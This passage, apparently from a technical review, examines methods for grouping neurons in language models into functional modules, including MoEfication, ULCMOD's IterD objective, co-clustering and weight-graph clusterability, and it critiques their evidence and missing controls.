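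A real layer can be divided in too many ways to compare them all. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used an algorithm that first merges strongly connected neurons into "super nodes". It then divides this smaller graph by swapping nodes between two halves, and repeats the halving until there are enough parts. Finally, it unpacks the super nodes and swaps individual neurons wherever this reduces the cut.

### How much the grouping matters for speed

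To compare the two procedures with random groups, the researchers let T5-Large use only 20% of its feed-forward neurons on each input. The tasks were judging sentiment (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and reading comprehension (RACE). These are the accuracies with a trained router:

| Grouping | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all neurons | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
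| Random groups | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Clusters of input weights | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Parts of the co-activation graph | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

Clustering neurons by their weights and partitioning their co-activation graph give nearly the same accuracy, and random groups are only a few points behind. With a near-ideal choice of experts in place of the router, random groups reached 87.3% on MNLI, against 88.8% for weight clusters and 89.1% for the co-activation graph. A converted model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its experts are real modules, because a good choice among random groups works almost as well.

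The groupings differed more with a deliberately crude router, which represented each expert by the input weights of one randomly chosen member. Accuracy on MNLI, where guessing gives about a third, was 68.5% with the co-activation groups and about 36% with both weight clusters and random groups. So one member of a co-activation group predicts fairly well when the whole group is needed. This suggests that clustering the co-activation graph produces more coherent groups than clustering the weights, even though a trained router closes the gap in accuracy.

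### Testing the experts for function

Five of the same researchers later studied function more directly in 2023 work on T5, in which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested whether neurons with the same function end up in the same expert. They divided three broad functions into 576 narrower ones, each a choice between two labels: 529 pairs of word senses, 39 types of fact (for example, telling true from false statements of a given relation) and 8 language tasks.

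For each sentence, they recorded a neuron's largest activation on any token. They then used average precision to score how well these values separated the two labels. To compute it, they ranked the sentences from highest to lowest activation and, at each positive sentence, took the share of sentences so far that were positive. The score is the average of these shares. For example, if two positive and two negative sentences are ranked positive, negative, positive, negative, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. Since a neuron might be less active on positive sentences, they also ranked in the opposite direction and kept the better score. They report that a useless neuron gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

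In each layer, they called the top 1% of neurons on a narrow function its specialised neurons. They divided the layer into 16 experts and counted how many specialised neurons each expert held, adding up the counts for all the word senses, all the facts or all the tasks. An expert counted as functional if its total was so high that chance would produce it less than once in a thousand times. The percentages in this table are the shares of T5's experts that passed:

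| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained T5, MoEfication experts | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

The random groups' high rate for word senses arises because the test assumes that the sense pairs are independent. Suppose a layer has 3,200 neurons in 16 random groups of 200. Each of the 529 sense pairs has 32 specialised neurons, so a group should hold about two of them per pair, or 1,058 in all. If the pairs are independent, chance differences between them mostly cancel, and a total above about 1,155 is rare enough to pass the test. Now suppose instead that the same 32 neurons are the best on every pair. A group containing three of them would total 3 × 529 = 1,587 and pass easily, and about a third of random groups would contain three or more. Real neurons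 are not this extreme, but the trained model evidently has some neurons that are specialised for many pairs, while the untrained model has few.

Testing each narrow function separately removes the problem. Random groups then passed 0.1% of the time, as expected with a one-in-a-thousand threshold. T5's experts passed 3.0% of the time for word senses, 3.8% for facts and 3.9% for tasks. The excess over chance is therefore about as large for word senses as for the other functions, although the combined test made the excess for word senses look marginal.

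The excess is harder to interpret because MoEfication is designed to group neurons that respond to the same inputs, and such neurons will have similar scores for predicting labels. Some enrichment therefore follows from the way the groups were made, and random groups don't control for this. The results for Switch Transformer, a Google model with built-in experts, are more persuasive because no one clustered its neurons. Tested separately, its experts passed 10.1% to 13.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random groups, as before.

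### Disturbing the experts

Average precision reflects only what a neuron responds to, so Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also intervened on the models. In T5, they used a finer division of 96 experts per layer, ranked the experts in the last four layers by their scores on four tasks, and added random noise to the activations of the highest-ranked ones. Adding noise to 10% of these experts lowered accuracy by nearly 30%, to roughly the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons, noise in whole experts did more damage than noise in the same number of neurons chosen individually for their high scores, both on the four tasks used for the ranking and on five others.

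The researchers conclude that neurons in an expert cooperate. Redundancy could also explain the result, because adding noise to individually chosen neurons may leave near-copies of them working, while adding it to a whole expert disturbs the copies too. But the researchers did not add noise to randomly chosen whole experts, which might also have been unusually harmful. The damage to the five other tasks suggests that these experts matter for language tasks in general, and the experiment did not test an unrelated ability that should have survived.

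In Switch Transformer, the researchers restricted which experts the router could choose in the last four layers, then trained the model briefly on each of seven tasks. The average score was 73.23 with all experts available, 72.78 without the functional experts and 74.45 with only the functional ones. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and on two tasks the model did slightly better without its functional experts than with all of them. The appendix lists standard deviations across eight runs that appear to be between one and four percentage points on most tasks. Because the model was trained after the restriction, the remaining experts could have learned to replace the excluded ones, so the experiment can't show how much the original model relied on the excluded experts.

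### Experts in Mistral 7B

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, used balanced k-means on input weights to split each layer of Mistral 7B, a larger and more modern model, into 128 clusters. Separately, they looked for neurons that were much more active on one kind of text, such as biology or program code, than on a broad mixture. (Their printed formula inverts the ratio of the two activity levels, which would select the least relevant neurons.) For each kind of text, they chose enough neurons that removing them lowered next-token accuracy on it by about 20%, which took 3.4% of the model's neurons on average.

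They then counted how many of the chosen neurons fell in each cluster and summarised the counts as a score that is 0.5 if the neurons are spread evenly and 1 if they all share one cluster. The neurons were more concentrated in the trained model than in a randomly initialised copy, and more so in early and late layers than in the middle. One explanation is that layers near the input and output deal with particular words, so similar input weights mean similar subjects, while the middle layers combine information in ways that can't be seen from input weights alone.

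This is modest support for weight clusters. Pochinkov and colleagues removed the chosen neurons but never the clusters, so they show only that the two groupings partly coincide. The chosen neurons also weren't always specific to one kind of text. Removing those chosen for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its original level, a much larger loss than removing those chosen for the proceedings caused. (Both collections may contain several languages.) The random copy also had a broadly similar pattern of overlap between the neurons for different kinds of text, so some of the apparent organisation exists before training.

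### When activations are no longer zero

Mistral and most other recent models are gated. Their gate function is usually Swish, which gives small negative values where ReLU gives zero, so almost no activation is exactly zero. Skipping a neuron therefore nearly always changes the layer's output.

The first solution was to change the model. To convert BERT-Large, whose activation function also lacks exact zeros, Zhang, Lin and colleagues replaced that function with ReLU and trained the model for another 400 steps. Accuracy on SST-2 fell only from 93.5% to 93.1%. This works for saving computation, but the experts come from the altered model and may not describe the original. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) instead runs balanced k-means on the gate weights $g_i$, on the reasonable view that the gate controls when a neuron is active.

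More recent methods record activations and count a neuron as active when its activation is large compared with the others, rather than whenever it is above zero. In *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) describe a method, first released as CMoE, that marks the ten neurons with the largest absolute activations on each token. Each neuron then has a row with one entry per token, which is 1 if the neuron was marked and 0 if it wasn't. When the team marked 1,000 neurons per token in Meta's Llama-2-7B to see the pattern more clearly, most neurons were rarely marked, but a few were marked on almost every token.

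They put the most frequently marked neurons in shared experts, which the model uses on every token, and divide the rest into equal groups of neurons with similar rows. In the standard setting, three of each layer's eight experts are shared, and the router chooses three of the other five. This keeps neurons that take part in nearly everything from being scattered among the groups, as they are in a plain partition. Shilov and colleagues similarly set aside 17 such neurons, although here the shared experts contain three-eighths of the layer. The choice of shared neurons seems fairly consistent. Those selected on mathematics, science and code overlapped by 80% to 86%, while random selections of that size would overlap by about 38%.

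The remaining groups are more doubtful. Pei and colleagues use 16,384 tokens and mark ten neurons per token, so the 11,008 neurons in a layer of Llama-2-7B have about 15 marks each on average. The shared neurons have far more than that, so many others must have almost empty rows. The method measures the distance between two neurons by counting the tokens on which their rows differ. Two neurons with five marks each and none in common differ on 10 tokens, while two with fifty marks each and forty in common differ on 20. The first pair counts as closer, although its neurons are never active together. Some of these experts may therefore be collections of rarely active neurons with little else in common.

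The new conversion works considerably better than MoEfication. With a quarter of the neurons skipped and some light retraining, Llama-2-7B scored 44.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. MoEfication's weight clusters scored 35.2% with their own router and 37.3% with the new one. The remaining difference of nearly seven points comes from the grouping, but the new method both clusters neurons by activity and sets the busiest ones aside, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Pei and colleagues also write that weight clusters beat co-activation groups in the original MoEfication work, but the published results show the near tie described above.

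In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) record only each neuron's gate value, averaged over each text. To check that this measures activity reasonably well, they kept only the half of the neurons with the largest gate values on each token. Llama-3-8B's average score on five benchmarks fell from 72.8 to 68.2, a smaller drop than three standard methods of deleting half the weights caused. But the gate value is only one factor in the activation, so a neuron with a large gate value still contributes almost nothing if $w_i \cdot x$ is tiny.

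They also let the size of the shared part differ between layers. For each neuron, they divide the standard deviation of its activity across tasks by its average activity, and they count the neuron as specialised if the ratio is above 0.6. The shared part takes up between 20% and 70% of a layer, and is smaller in layers with more specialised neurons. Balanced k-means then groups the neurons outside the shared part by their activity profiles. With a quarter of the neurons skipped and no retraining, Llama-3-8B averaged 60.4, compared with 57.2 using Pei and colleagues' method.

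Zhao and colleagues found most of the specialised neurons in the middle layers, while Pochinkov and colleagues found the best match between clusters and kinds of text in the early and late ones. Both results can be true if the few specialised neurons in early and late layers have similar input weights, while the many in the middle layers have different ones. In that case, weights are a poor basis for grouping neurons in the middle layers, which is a good reason to use activity records there instead.

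### Equal sizes, one layer at a time

All these methods fix the size of an expert in advance for computational convenience. *Spectral-MoE* (October 2026) uses 128 neurons per expert in every model it converts, which gives 86 experts per layer in Llama-2-7B and 148 in Qwen2.5-7B. It builds these groups either with Pei and colleagues' method or by training the division and the router together.

Nothing suggests that functions come in equal sizes. Suppose neurons 1 to 4 of a six-neuron layer are often active together, with a weight of 3 on each of the six edges between them, and neurons 5 and 6 are joined by an edge of weight 3. The natural division, into groups of four and two, cuts no edges. The best division into two groups of three cuts edges with a total weight of 9 out of 21, and it puts one of the first four neurons with neurons 5 and 6, which are never active when it is. In a real layer,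 a function that uses 200 neurons has to spread over at least seven experts of 32, and one that uses five neurons shares its expert with 27 others. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that real modules might differ in size or contain smaller modules.

Dividing each layer separately is just as restrictive. If a model handles French with neurons in twenty layers, those neurons end up in at least twenty experts, and the procedure doesn't link them. The addition group that Shilov and colleagues found has eight neurons across two layers. Experts of 32 neurons, each confined to one layer, would mix these eight with unrelated neurons and couldn't bring them all together. Yu and colleagues relax both restrictions by sorting the neurons of all layers together and preferring groups of balanced size instead of fixing the size.

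## Partitioning neurons and inputs together

*Configurable Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of modular approaches to language models, lists the organisation of neuron groups across layers as unexplored, since earlier work had mostly grouped neurons within single layers. Yu and colleagues took up this problem with ULCMOD (Unsupervised LLM Cross-layer Module Discovery), which they published in 2026 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. Its search algorithm is called IterD (Iterative Decoupling).

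A module in ULCMOD consists of a set of neurons and a set of text samples on which those neurons are unusually active. Every neuron and every sample belongs to exactly one module. The method groups neurons and samples at the same time because nobody knows in advance which functions the model keeps separate. If researchers first collected mathematics prompts and then looked for the neurons most active on them, they would find "mathematics neurons" whether or not the model uses the same neurons for all mathematics. Because ULCMOD also forms the sample groups, the samples in a module should show what its neurons do.

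Yu and colleagues applied this to the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took 8,400 instruction samples from the public collection Infinity-Instruct and used 7,000 of them to find the modules. For the smallest model, the resulting table has a row for each of 250,880 neurons and a column for each of the 7,000 samples. Each cell holds a neuron's average activation on one sample, standardised so that every row averages zero.

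### The objective

Let $U_k$ be the neurons in module $k$, $S_k$ its samples, and $A_{ij}$ the standardised activation of neuron $i$ on sample $j$. If we reorder the table so that each module's neurons and samples sit together, the modules form $K$ blocks along the diagonal, and block $k$ has $|U_k||S_k|$ cells. The first part of the objective, $\xi$, is the average activation inside the blocks:

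$$\xi = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in U_k}\sum_{j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} |U_k||S_k|}$$

Cells outside the blocks aren't in the formula, but they still matter indirectly, because a row that averages zero can be high inside its block only if it is low elsewhere.

The second part, $B$, is the harmonic mean of the block sizes, and the objective $L$ is the product of the two:

$$B = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}} \qquad\qquad L = \xi \cdot B$$

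A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest values. If one block has 100 cells and another has 1, their ordinary mean size is 50.5 but their harmonic mean is about 2, so a single tiny module greatly lowers the score.

Without $B$, the search could choose a partition that scores well only because of unusual samples. Suppose that most neurons are far above their averages on one prompt. One module could contain that prompt and all the neurons but one, and the other could contain the last neuron and all the other prompts. This partition would have a high $\xi$, but its modules would cover only about 258,000 of the 1.76 billion cells. $B$ rules it out because $B$ is about 32,000 times smaller for this partition than for two equal modules.

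### Four neurons and four samples

A small example shows how the two parts can conflict. These are standardised activations:

| Neuron | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| n2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| n3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| n4 | 1.18 | −0.78 | 0.78 | −1.18 |

Module 1 has samples s1 and s2, and module 2 has s3 and s4. Neurons n1 and n2 clearly belong in module 1 and n3 in module 2. Neuron n4 fits module 1 slightly better than module 2, because its activations add up to +0.4 on s1 and s2 and to −0.4 on s3 and s4.

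| Placement of n4 | Sum inside the blocks | $\xi$ | Block sizes | $B$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With n1 and n2 | 4.4 + 2 = 6.4 | 6.4 / 8 = 0.8 | 6 and 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| With n3 | 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 | 5.6 / 8 = 0.7 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 2.8 |

The objective puts n4 with n3, the neuron it resembles less, because the gain in balance outweighs the loss in activation. It would put n4 with n1 and n2 only if n4's sum on s1 and s2 were above about 0.86 (n1's is 2), with the opposite sum on s3 and s4.

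### How IterD searches

IterD starts from some partition of the neurons and samples, which can be random or come from a standard clustering method, and then repeats two steps:

1. Keep the sample groups fixed and go through the neurons one at a time. For each neuron, calculate $L$ for every module it could join, and move it to the best one immediately, so that the next neuron is compared with the updated modules.
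2. Keep the new neuron groups fixed and do the same for the samples.

The search ends after a full round in which nothing moves. It always reaches such a point, though which one depends on the start.

Suppose the search on the small table starts with n4 in module 1, where $L$ is 2.4. Moving n1 or n2 to module 2 would lower $L$ to 1.2, so both stay. Neuron n3 can't move, because that would leave module 2 without neurons. Moving n4 raises $L$ to 2.8, so it changes modules. IterD then tries moving the samples, but no move gives an $L$ above 1.42. Nothing moves in the second round, and the search ends.

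In a real model, one neuron is such a small part of its module that we can separate the two influences on its placement. While $\xi$ is positive, adding neuron $i$ to module $k$ raises $L$ by a proportion of approximately

$$\frac{|S_k|\,(\bar a_{ik} - \xi)}{\xi D} + \frac{1}{H\,|U_k|^2\,|S_k|}$$

Here $\bar a_{ik}$ is the neuron's average activation on the module's samples, $D$ is the total number of cells in all the blocks, and $H$ is the sum of $1/(|U_k||S_k|)$ over the modules. The first term depends on how well the neuron fits the samples. The second is a bonus for joining a module with few neurons, and it doesn't depend on the neuron.

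When two modules are the same size, the bonuses are equal and the neuron simply goes where it fits better. The bonuses matter more as the sizes diverge. Take the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five modules, equal sample groups and the reported $\xi$ of 0.465. Three modules have the average number of neurons, one has fewer and one has more. The last column gives how much higher a neuron's average activation must be on the larger module's samples before it joins that module instead of the smaller one:

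| Smaller module | Larger module | Preference needed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | Average size | 0 |
| 1% below average | 1% above | 0.02 |
| 5% below | 5% above | 0.09 |
| 20% below | 20% above | 0.40 |
| 50% below | 50% above | 1.46 |

The balance term is therefore negligible near equal sizes, but at a 20% difference the preference needed is almost as large as the average activation inside the modules. If the sample groups are equal, neurons with no preference go to whichever module has the fewest neurons, so some members of a module called "mathematics" may be there only to balance the module sizes. Listing each neuron's margin between its best and second-best module would show how many.

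### A ceiling on balance

$B$ has a maximum that depends only on the size of the table and the number of modules. A harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean of the same numbers, and a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean. With $N$ neurons and $M$ samples, this gives

$$B \;\le\; \Big(\prod_k |U_k||S_k|\Big)^{1/K} = \Big(\prod_k |U_k|\Big)^{1/K}\Big(\prod_k |S_k|\Big)^{1/K} \;\le\; \frac{N}{K}\cdot\frac{M}{K} = \frac{NM}{K^2}$$

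$B$ reaches this ceiling only when all modules have the same number of neurons and the same number of samples. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model and five modules, the ceiling is 250,880 × 7,000 / 25, or 70.2 million. Yu and colleagues report 67.5 million, which is 96% of it. Their modules are similar in size because the objective rewards similar sizes, so the balance tells us nothing about the model. (The remaining 4% is what one would expect if the sample groups were equal and the neuron counts typically differed from their average by about 20%. The balance term would then still affect many neurons.)

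The ceiling falls with the square of $K$, which makes $L$ useless for choosing the number of modules. The table gives the results for the same model, with $B$ and $L$ in millions:

| Modules | Ceiling of $B$ | Reported $B$ | Reported $\xi$ | Reported $L$ | $L$ divided by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.2 | 67.5 | 0.465 | 31.4 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 16.9 | 0.711 | 12.0 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 0.892 | 6.6 | 0.85 |
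| 20 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.048 | 4.4 | 1.00 |

Five modules look seven times better than twenty when judged by $L$. Two would probably look better still, since two equal modules need a $\xi$ of only about 0.07 to beat the score for five. Dividing by the ceiling reverses the order, but this isn't evidence that twenty is best, because $\xi$ tends to rise as modules get smaller and each neuron can be matched to a narrower set of samples. $L$ also grows with the number of neurons. For five modules, it is 64.6 million in the 7-billion-parameter model, about twice the value in the smallest model, although $\xi$ is slightly lower (0.445).

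### Comparison with standard clustering

Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five other methods:

- k-means;
- mini-batch k-means, which updates its centres from small random batches;
- agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups;
- spectral clustering, which works on a matrix of similarities between neurons;
- spectral co-clustering, which groups the rows and columns of a table together.

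They first compressed each neuron's row with principal component analysis, which keeps the main directions of variation. Some methods were too slow to run on all the neurons, so they ran these on 10,000 small clusters that k-means had already formed.

IterD had the highest $L$ in every setting, but much of its lead came from its more balanced modules. With twenty modules in the smallest model, its $L$ was eleven times that of k-means (4.4 million against 0.4 million). Its $\xi$ was only 11% higher, while its $B$ was about ten times as large. Ordinary k-means does not encourage groups of equal size. The scikit-learn documentation page *Clustering text documents using k-means* shows that the algorithm can produce very uneven clusters from an unlucky random start.

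IterD's lead over k-means may also come partly from its starting point. The code that rank-Yu published as *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* runs a clustering stage before the iterative one. If IterD starts from a k-means partition and makes only moves that don't lower $L$, it can't end with a lower $L$ than that partition. A balanced version of k-means, like those used to split single layers into experts, would have been a more informative baseline.

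### Predicting the category of a prompt

A second test doesn't use the objective. For each sample, Yu and colleagues average the standardised activations in each module, which reduces the whole model to $K$ numbers:

$$x_{jk} = \frac{1}{|U_k|}\sum_{i \in U_k} A_{ij}$$

They train a linear classifier on the 7,000 samples from the search to predict a sample's category from these numbers, and measure its accuracy on the 1,400 test samples. They call this accuracy "function module informativeness".

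In the 7-billion-parameter model with fifteen modules, logistic regression, a linear classifier, classified 82.4% of the 1,400 samples correctly with IterD's modules and 79.1% with k-means modules, a difference of 46 samples. IterD also came first in all 24 combinations of model, number of modules and classifier, so its advantage is probably real, though it was sometimes tiny. With five modules in the smallest model, IterD beat agglomerative clustering by three or four samples.

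The accuracies also show that $\xi$ is the useful part of the objective here. For the 7-billion-parameter model with fifteen modules, the six methods rank in exactly the same order on accuracy as on $\xi$, but in a different order on $L$. Spectral co-clustering has nearly four times the $L$ of k-means (7.7 million against 2.0 million) because its modules are much closer to equal in size, yet its accuracy is lower, at 74.9%. With ten modules, accuracy follows $\xi$ less closely, but the test still gives no reason to think that modules should be equal in size.

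It also tests how much information remains after averaging, which is a weak test of the boundaries between modules. Swapping a few hundred neurons between modules of 35,000 would barely change the averages.

### Three missing controls

Yu and colleagues did not include a random partition among their baselines. Its $\xi$ would be close to zero, but its accuracy on the label test is hard to predict. Two large random groups of neurons would have similar averages on every prompt, but the small differences between those averages would still vary with the prompt, and a classifier could use them. If fifteen random groups reached 70%, the 82.4% would be much less impressive than it seems next to the 14% expected from guessing.

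*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) describes a suitable control. For each module in a small trained network, it measures how well the module's neurons predict an intermediate result of the computation, and compares this with 200 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer. The equivalent for ULCMOD would be to compare its partition with 200 random ones that shuffle neurons between modules within each layer, keeping the number of neurons each module has there.

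Yu and colleagues offer as visual evidence a heatmap of the average activation of each neuron group on each sample group, in which the diagonal stands out. Some contrast is guaranteed because the search maximises those diagonal values. The contrast is far too large to be noise, since five modules would reach a $\xi$ of only about 0.03 in a table of independent random numbers. But activity can be correlated without falling into separate groups, so comparing the modules with a random partition would not settle whether they have natural boundaries.

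Suppose instead that neurons and samples were spread evenly around a circle, and that a neuron's activation depended only on the angle between its position $\theta_i$ and the sample's position $\varphi_j$:

$$A_{ij} = \sqrt{2}\,\cos(\theta_i - \varphi_j)$$

This table has no groups. If we cut the circle into five equal arcs and pair the neurons and samples in each arc, $B$ is at its maximum and $\xi$ is 1.24, more than twice the highest value reported for five modules in any of the three models (0.533). The heatmap would have a bright diagonal too. Neurons just on either side of a cut would be almost identical but in different modules, and rotating all the cuts by the same angle would give a different partition with the same score.

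Repeated runs could help detect such a case, because the boundaries would move from run to run. Yu and colleagues report a single result for each setting, with no spread over random starts and no measure of whether the same neurons end up together. The missing spread also affects the label test, because K-means from another start might gain or lose some of the 46 samples that separate it from IterD.

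The third omission is ablation. None of the six stages in the released code, from building the dataset to testing the classifier, changes the model's activations. An experiment could replace the activations in one module with their averages and measure the model's performance on each of the seven categories. With ten modules, each contains about a tenth of the model's neurons, and removing any tenth might do serious damage, so the experiment would also have to remove an equally large random set spread over the same layers and compare the damage. Shilov and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the six neurons that handle the word after "an", and found that removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. For ULCMOD's much larger modules, one would want to see that removing the coding module harms coding far more than writing.

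### Naming the modules

The partition gives each module only as a list of neuron numbers. To name the modules, Yu and colleagues calculate each module's average activation on every sample and select the samples with the highest values. They put the selected samples for all the modules into one prompt, ask a language model what each module's samples have in common, and take the names from its summaries.

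In one example with five modules, the language model described them as follows:

- instructions that set a task or persona, such as "I want you to act as...";
- short, direct queries;
- text in languages other than English;
- creative writing;
- algorithmic programming problems.

These don't match the dataset's seven categories, which is mildly encouraging because the search evidently found something other than the labels used to choose the data. But only the last two resemble functions. The first three describe the form or language of a prompt, and "short, direct queries" may be largely an effect of averaging. The opening tokens make up a large share of a short prompt, so neurons that respond to the start of any text will look specialised for short prompts.

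Even a good summary describes only the module's top samples. With five modules, the average module has 1,400 samples, so a list of 50 would cover less than 4% of them. The prompt also asks what the samples have in common, so the language model may report a theme even if there isn't one. The prompt leaves out samples on which the module is inactive, which are needed to check whether the theme is specific to the module. Finally, a name based on inputs doesn't describe what the neurons contribute to the output.

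This way of naming can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neuron 221 in BERT, an early Google language model. In one dataset, the sentences that activated the neuron most suggested that it detected song titles. In another, made up of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Combinations of several activations produced the same illusion, so averaging over a module does not prevent it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) concludes that the choice of dataset matters and that researchers should confirm explanations on more than one, but Yu and colleagues use only one.

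A simple check would be to show people a module's name and two new prompts, and ask which prompt activates the module more. If they usually chose correctly on prompts from another source, and on ordinary prompts as well as extreme ones, the names would deserve some trust.

Much of the paper's interpretation depends on these names. With ten modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, the number of neurons per layer in the "Information Retrieval" module peaks sharply at layers 1 and 2, while "Algorithmic Programming" peaks at layer 23 and "Mathematics & Physics" at layers 15 and 32. Yu and colleagues conclude that simple functions rely on early layers and complex ones on later layers. The peaks are probably not accidental, since every layer has the same number of neurons and a random partition would spread each module almost evenly across layers. The conclusion about complexity is less secure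 because it holds only if the names are right. One module is called "Non-English 2", which suggests that the language model gave two modules the same name and did not identify what distinguishes them.

The paper also claims that the names form a hierarchy, with broad modules splitting into narrower ones as $K$ increases. On a map of the neurons, the modules for programming, mathematics and science are close together. Neurons that are close on such a map have similar activation records, but they don't necessarily take part in the same computation.

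### Older ways of grouping rows and columns

Co-clustering, or biclustering, groups the rows and columns of a table together, and it is decades old. *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* (Dhillon, 2001) introduced spectral co-clustering, one of the baselines for IterD. The method treats a table of documents and words as a graph in which each edge joins a word to a document, with a weight that reflects how often the word occurs there. A good grouping cuts little edge weight relative to the total weight in each group.

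Finding the best cut exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. Dhillon therefore gives each node a continuous position instead of a fixed group. For two groups, the positions come from the second left and right singular vectors of the rescaled table. These vectors capture the strongest pattern of joint variation after the trivial one, which reflects overall frequency. They place every word and document on the same line, and a clustering step then divides the line into two groups.

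For ten modules in the smallest Qwen model, spectral co-clustering comes close to IterD on balance (15.1 million against 16.9 million) but falls well behind on $\xi$ (0.522 against 0.711). It is at a disadvantage, though, because the usual rescaling divides by the square root of each row's sum. This works for word counts, which have positive sums, but every row of standardised activations sums to zero. The table therefore needs some adjustment first, such as adding a constant to every cell, and Yu and colleagues don't explain which adjustment they made.

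IterD's procedure is closer to the one in *Information-Theoretic Co-clustering* (Dhillon, Mallela and Modha, 2003). That algorithm also alternates between rows and columns and never lowers its objective, the amount of information that the row groups still carry about the column groups. *Biclustering with Alternating K-Means* (2020) uses paired groups, as ULCMOD does. In a table of 104 tissue samples and 182 genes, it split the samples into two groups that almost perfectly matched breast and colon cancer. The diagnoses gave a way to check these groups, but language models have no known correct grouping. IterD's baselines include neither method, although both are more similar to it than agglomerative clustering is.

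Sudoso (2024), in *An SDP-based Branch-and-Cut Algorithm for Biclustering*, also assigns each row and column to exactly one block, but with another objective. It divides the sum of each block by the square root of the block's size and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|U_k||S_k|}} \sum_{i \in U_k}\sum_{j \in S_k} A_{ij}$$

On the table of four neurons, this objective reverses IterD's decision, though both objectives are reasonable and reward dense blocks. Placing n4 with n3 gives 4/√4 + 1.6/√4 = 2.8, and placing it with n1 and n2 gives 4.4/√6 + 2/√2 = 3.21, so n4 now joins the neurons it resembles more.

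Sudoso's algorithm also proves how close its answer is to the best possible one, which IterD can't do. On real gene data, it solved tables with between 248 and 1,248 rows and columns in total to within 0.1% of the optimum. The table for the smallest Qwen model has 257,880 rows and columns, about 200 times as many as the largest of these. An exact check of the full partition is therefore infeasible, but an exact method adapted to $L$ could measure how far below the best partition IterD usually stops on a small sample of neurons and prompts.

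## Finding communities in a graph of neurons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues built co-activation graphs for T5 one layer at a time and divided each graph into parts of equal size. A graph can instead include neurons from the whole model, and an algorithm can search it for communities, which are groups of neurons with many strong edges between them. A community can be any size and span any number of layers. What we can learn about the model from a community depends on what the edges measure and how dense a group must be to count as a community.

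### Edges from weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, took the edges directly from a network's weights. They studied image classifiers, in which a separate weight links each neuron to each neuron in the next layer. The edge between two neurons has the absolute value of that weight, so building the graph requires no data. They then looked for a division into $K$ groups with a low normalised cut:

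$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{W(C_k)}{\mathrm{vol}(C_k)}$$

Here $W(C_k)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $k$, and $\mathrm{vol}(C_k)$ is the total edge weight at each neuron, summed over the group. Dividing by the volume makes the method less likely to cut off a single weakly connected neuron. The n-cut divided by $K$ is the average share of a group's edge weight that leads outside the group.

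Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering to search for such a division. It gives each neuron a continuous position, here with $K$ coordinates, and then clusters the positions, much as Dhillon's method does for words and documents.

Even a random network can be divided in better and worse ways, so they compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within every layer. They trained one set of networks to recognise handwritten digits using dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and then pruned 90% of the weights. With ten groups, the n-cut averaged 6.69, against 7.42 for the shuffled copies (standard deviation 0.03). The difference can't be chance, but 67% of a typical group's edge weight still leads outside the group, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies, so the groups are far from separate.

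The result also varied with the training method and the number of groups. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably easier to divide than their shuffled copies, but medium-sized networks trained on smaller images mostly weren't unless training combined dropout with pruning. When the pruned networks trained on digits were divided into two groups instead of ten, none differed significantly from its shuffled copies.

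To test whether the structure depends on the task, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, the two digits always matched and the correct output was that digit. In the other, the correct output was the last digit of their sum, so processing the two halves separately could be useful. The adding networks were easier to divide relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were no lower.

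Much the same team then tested whether the groups matter to the network. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) compared the damage from removing each group with the damage from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. For unusually many groups, removal did more damage than removing their random counterparts, but on average it often did no more, and in some networks it did less. The team also tried a graph whose edges measured the correlation between two neurons' activations, and it worked about as well as the weight graph. Clustering can therefore help find a few groups worth studying, although most of the partition may mean little.

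Weight graphs are harder to build for a language model, because no single weight joins two neurons in different layers. Neuron $i$ adds its output weights $v_i$ to a shared representation, and every later neuron reads from it. The product $w_j \cdot v_i$ could serve as the strength of the direct connection, but Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. The product also leaves out whatever attention does between the two neurons, and it doesn't measure how often the model uses both for the same prediction.

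### Edges from shared predictions

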